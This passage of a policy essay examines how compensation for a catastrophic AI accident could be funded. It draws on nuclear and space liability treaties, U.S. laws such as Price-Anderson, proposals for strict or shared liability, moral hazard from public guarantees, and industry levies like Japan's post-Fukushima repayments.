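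These schemes protect foreigners less than principle 8 would require. Public money under the Brussels convention covers only damage in member states and some damage at sea. Finland makes its operators liable without limit for damage in Finland but caps their liability for damage abroad at 1.2 billion euros. In Spain the amount depends on which treaties the victim's country has joined. A country outside these treaties can have a much weaker claim than a member state equally close to the reactor. Its government may prefer to pay for prevention. The International Law Commission mentions that Western European governments, whose citizens were among the likely victims, funded safety work at Eastern European nuclear plants.

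A separate treaty with members around the world, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, provides a shared fund of 117.9 million special drawing rights (about 165 million dollars) for an accident. Members promise to contribute when an accident happens rather than paying in advance. The convention normally reserves half of the fund for victims outside the country where the plant is located. Britain joined on January 1, 2026, according to the UK government's *Nuclear third party liability for advanced nuclear technologies*.

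The United States relies mainly on the nuclear industry to pay for nuclear accidents. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would cover only 50 to 65 million dollars, and the government guaranteed a further layer (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). Congress later moved the burden for large reactors onto their owners. If damages now exceed the 500 million dollars of insurance that a reactor's owner must carry, the owners of all 94 American reactors pay up to 158 million dollars per reactor. Together with the insurance, this provides up to 15.35 billion dollars. The owners pay in yearly installments of up to about 25 million dollars per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If damages exceed this total and a small surcharge, Congress may choose to provide more money.

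### Who pays America's share for an accident abroad

If a reactor in another member country has a serious accident, the United States may have to contribute to the Supplementary Compensation fund. If taxpayers covered that contribution, they would be paying for a foreign industry's accident, which is even harder to justify than paying for a domestic one. Congress addressed this in a 2007 law. Under the U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation*, the contribution should not "shift to Federal taxpayers liability risks for nuclear incidents at foreign installations". Instead, American companies that supply the nuclear industry are to pay it after the accident, in shares that reflect their risk.

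It makes sense to charge suppliers, such as the companies that sold the pumps or designed the reactor, because the treaty protects them from lawsuits by directing victims' claims to the plant's operator. American taxpayers get no comparable benefit.

The rule has mostly not been put into practice. Congress told the energy secretary to set the suppliers' shares by regulation within three years, by December 2010. The U.S. Department of Energy (2014) proposed a formula four years late, and there appears to be no final rule, although the instruction was still in the U.S. Code in November 2025. If a foreign reactor melted down tomorrow, the treaty would still oblige the United States to contribute, and the Treasury would presumably have to find the money until the department could bill the suppliers. That sum would be small for the federal government, but a missing formula would matter much more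 after an AI accident that left 40 billion dollars unpaid.

### The state that launches a rocket

Space law makes the state pay first. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage that a space object does on the ground in another country, whether or not anyone was careless, and there is no upper limit. A country counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site, so it is liable when a private company launches from its soil. The International Law Commission treats space as essentially the only field where states have accepted this kind of liability.

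The convention covers only foreigners. If an American rocket fell on an American's farm in Florida, the farmer would have to rely on American law, while a farmer in the Bahamas could ask the Bahamian government to claim compensation from the United States.

The one well-known claim concerns Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris widely. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars finding and removing the debris, claimed about 6 million from the Soviet Union, and accepted 3 million in 1981. The Soviet government admitted no liability. The payment came to just over one cent per Soviet citizen, and the state owned the satellite, so the case is poor evidence of how a government would respond to a claim for billions over a private company's launch.

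Space is also a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. In 1972 nearly all launches were government projects, so making the state liable was much the same as making the operator liable. Private launch companies came later and fell under the same rule. The present AI boom has been mostly private from the start, so governments that accepted the same terms would be taking on private companies' liabilities. Even for space, governments try to pass some of the cost back to companies. Under a scheme Congress created in 1988, American launch companies must insure against claims by outsiders, up to a maximum of $500 million, and the government undertakes to ask Congress for money to cover claims above the insured amount, up to a further limit.

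### Proposals for AI companies

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology. It would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than a billion dollars of property damage within a year. In its summary of the bill, the institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the company has the evidence. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, defends strict liability by comparing AI development with blasting or keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for harm however careful they were.

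The bill would help victims get a judgment against the company, but it would do little about the 40 billion dollars. It doesn't require insurance or create a compensation fund, and it exempts passive investors and lenders, so a company that can pay only 20 billion would still pay only that much. More money would be available only if several developers had contributed to the same model, because victims could then collect the whole sum from any of them.

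Foreign victims might be able to use such a law. It would apply if the harm happened in the state that adopted it or if people there could use the model, and most leading models are available throughout the United States. But a depositor in Malawi would have to persuade a court that lost savings count as damage to property and that the case should be heard in the United States. In 1986 an American judge sent the Bhopal victims' claims against Union Carbide to the courts of India.

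*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme that does address the unpaid part. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading AI companies would have to cover the rest. Each would contribute according to how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman borrows the idea from American insurance, where surviving insurers pay the customers of one that has failed. The scheme is meant to encourage companies to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on outside audits, because each could lose money from a rival's recklessness.

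The main doubt is whether a handful of companies could pay this much. A nuclear accident would cost American reactor owners 158 million dollars per reactor, but if the AI company in the invented case had four large rivals, each would owe 10 billion. If they could pay only 6 billion each, taxpayers would still owe the remaining 16 billion, or 160 dollars each instead of 400. Friedman mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States 16 trillion dollars, and no group of AI companies could pay for damage on that scale.

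The insurance model also leaves the public paying part of a bill that seems to fall on the industry, because many American states let insurers deduct some or all of these contributions from their state taxes over several years. A law for AI companies would have to rule this out if it was meant to protect taxpayers.

Tran suggests the nuclear arrangement as one possible model for compensation across borders. Under it, private insurance pays first, then a national fund, then money from several countries together. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called in November 2025 for compulsory insurance on the nuclear pattern. But Tran does not recommend a particular design and sees several obstacles. Poorer countries may be unable to meet the minimum amounts. Countries with little AI industry will ask why they should help pay for accidents in countries with a lot of it, as countries with few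 or no reactors asked about nuclear power. And governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

Tran also reports that few scholars want the state to pay all the compensation for AI accidents. The exception is where the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it, as in a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The case for this exception is good when a regulator invites a company to try an unproven medical system on patients, because the regulator has helped to choose the risk and the public gets the knowledge that the trial produces. The case is weaker if the state merely watches a trial that the company would have run anyway. The European Union's AI Act leaves companies liable for damage to others in its sandboxes.

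Public guarantees became a political issue in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might backstop the company's borrowing for chips and data centers. She soon took back the word "backstop," and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had separately described the government as an insurer of last resort. He explained that he meant catastrophes such as a huge cyberattack, and that he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies.

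A guarantee for OpenAI's loans would protect lenders who chose to do business with the company and charge interest for the risk, while a guarantee for victims of a cyberattack, such as bank customers, would protect people who made no such choice. Objections to bailing out investors therefore do not automatically apply to compensating bank customers, although a politician who has promised "no bailout" may find the difference awkward to explain.

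Some proposals would reduce what companies owe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified companies would get protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. Certification might make accidents rarer. But if a criminal used a certified company's model to corrupt the foreign banks' records, the company might owe nothing, and the unpaid damage would be 60 billion dollars instead of 40 billion. The scheme would not use taxpayers' money, but it would leave victims with the loss, and their governments would then have more reason to ask the host state to pay.

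The table compares the existing arrangements with the proposals that would decide who pays.

| Scheme | Who pays first | When taxpayers pay | Foreign victims | Company's reason to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 principles (International Law Commission) | Operator and its insurer | Perhaps, if the operator and any industry fund fall short | Same treatment as victims at home | Strong, up to any cap |
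| Brussels convention | Operator, for at least €700 million | Above the operator's amount, up to €1.5 billion | Public money mostly for member states only | Strong, up to any cap |
| Large American reactors | Owner's insurer, then all reactor owners | If Congress votes extra money | Included if the accident happens in the US | Weaker, since every owner pays the same charge per reactor |
| Space Liability Convention | Launching state | At once, unless the company reimburses the state | Only foreigners can claim | Depends on what the state charges the company |
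| Strict liability bill (Future of Life Institute) | Developers of the model | Never | Possibly included | Strong, up to everything it owns |
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | Company that did the damage, then its rivals | Never | Depends on ordinary liability law | Strong if rivals pay only after it has run out of money |
| State-backed fund for sandboxes (Tran) | The state, if it finances the whole fund | From the first claim | Left open | Weak unless the company contributes |

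### Whether a public guarantee encourages carelessness

People tend to take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. One objection is that taxpayers who cover part of AI companies' losses subsidize recklessness. Tran adds that such a scheme may leave the public with the losses while the companies keep the profits, and that countries might compete to offer the laxest rules.

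How far this is true depends on whom the state promises to pay. Suppose again that the 60-billion-dollar accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and that the company could halve that chance with a safety test costing 150 million dollars a year. The test would reduce total losses by an average of 300 million dollars a year. But the company and its insurers can lose only 20 billion, so their share of that reduction is 100 million. This is less than the test costs, which gives the company a financial reason to skip it.

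Now the state promises the victims that it will pay the remaining 40 billion. The company and its insurers still stand to lose 20 billion, so the promise doesn't change their calculation. The company was never going to pay the other 40 billion, and the promise only moves that loss from the victims to taxpayers. Friedman makes a similar point about ordinary liability law, under which the public already bears part of the cost when a company cannot pay for a catastrophe.

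A promise to the company would be much worse. If the state agreed to pay all the company's debts to victims above 5 billion dollars, the test would save the company and its insurers only 25 million dollars a year. It is therefore safest for the state to guarantee the victims' compensation and pay only after the company has run out of money. Friedman sees a drawback in letting a company fail, since it might be close to an important advance in safety, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy its assets. The state could instead rescue the business but let its owners lose their shares.

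Even a promise to compensate victims can indirectly make people careless. A foreign bank has less reason to check the system before buying it if someone will cover the loss, and its government has less reason to demand inspections. The company's owners might also pay themselves larger dividends, leaving 10 billion dollars for victims instead of 20 billion, because nobody abroad would have much reason to object. The host state would then owe 50 billion. The state can prevent this by making the company hold a minimum amount of insurance and capital, which principle 4 requires anyway.

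The guarantee would give the finance ministry a reason to supervise the company closely, but ministries do not always do so. In the 1980s the American government insured deposits at savings and loan associations, which mainly financed home mortgages, and charged careful and reckless associations the same rate. When many of them became insolvent, regulators let them stay open. Their owners had no equity left to lose, so some made very risky investments with insured deposits. The cleanup cost taxpayers about 124 billion dollars. AI companies differ from banks, but a government that wanted its AI industry to stay ahead of a foreign rival's would also be tempted to supervise it loosely.

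### Getting the money back through levies

A government can answer much of this objection by charging the industry for the guarantee. In the example, promising to cover 40 billion dollars costs the state an average of 400 million a year, because the chance of an accident is 1 percent. If the company must pay that amount, and the charge falls to 200 million once it adopts the safety test, the test saves the company and its insurers 300 million altogether. The test is then worth its price of 150 million, and taxpayers are paid for the risk they carry.

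This works only if the charge depends on what the company does about safety. The measures Friedman proposes for dividing the rivals' shares, such as computing power and revenue, are easy to check, but they would not change if a company ran another test. A levy based on them would raise money without rewarding care. A levy based on inspectors' judgments could do both, if the inspectors can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

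Governments also often charge too little. The Price-Anderson Act set the annual fee for a federal guarantee at 30 dollars per thermal megawatt of reactor capacity. A large reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts would have paid 90,000 dollars a year for up to 500 million dollars of cover. This price was fair only if the chance of a full payout was about 1 in 5,600 a year, and nobody in 1957 had the evidence to show that it was.

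The state can also pay the victims first and recover the money afterward, as Japan did after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Japan's nuclear operators are liable without limit, but the plant's owner, TEPCO, had financial cover of only 120 billion yen. By 2025 it had paid more than 11 trillion yen (over 70 billion dollars) in compensation. The state provided most of the money through a special body, which TEPCO and the other nuclear operators are repaying over decades. The operators recover much of this through electricity bills, and taxpayers bear the interest on the state's borrowing.

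Japanese households cannot easily do without electricity, which makes the repayments fairly secure. AI revenue could disappear faster. Suppose the host state borrows 40 billion dollars at 4 percent interest and imposes a 2 percent levy on AI sales of 200 billion a year. The levy raises 4 billion a year and repays the loan in about 13 years. If the accident frightens customers and sales fall by half, repayment takes about 41 years. If the accident leads governments to ban the technology, taxpayers will never get most of their money back.

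Careful companies will object, with some justification, to paying for a bankrupt rival's accident. But they profited from the same loose rules on insurance, and unlike the campaigner against the industry, they chose to be in the business. Their customers would probably pay part of the levy through higher prices, but they also gained from the missing insurance. It would be sensible to exempt a bank whose records the system destroyed.

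A bigger worry for taxpayers is that the levy may not last. The American Superfund program, which cleans up toxic waste sites, recovers costs from polluters and was also funded by taxes on oil and chemical companies. Those taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress did not begin to restore them until 2021. In between, general taxpayers paid a growing share. A government that guarantees compensation for AI accidents should therefore write the levy into the same law, with a rate that takes effect automatically when the state pays a claim. A later parliament could still repeal the levy, but it would have to do so openly and explain to taxpayers why they would not be repaid.
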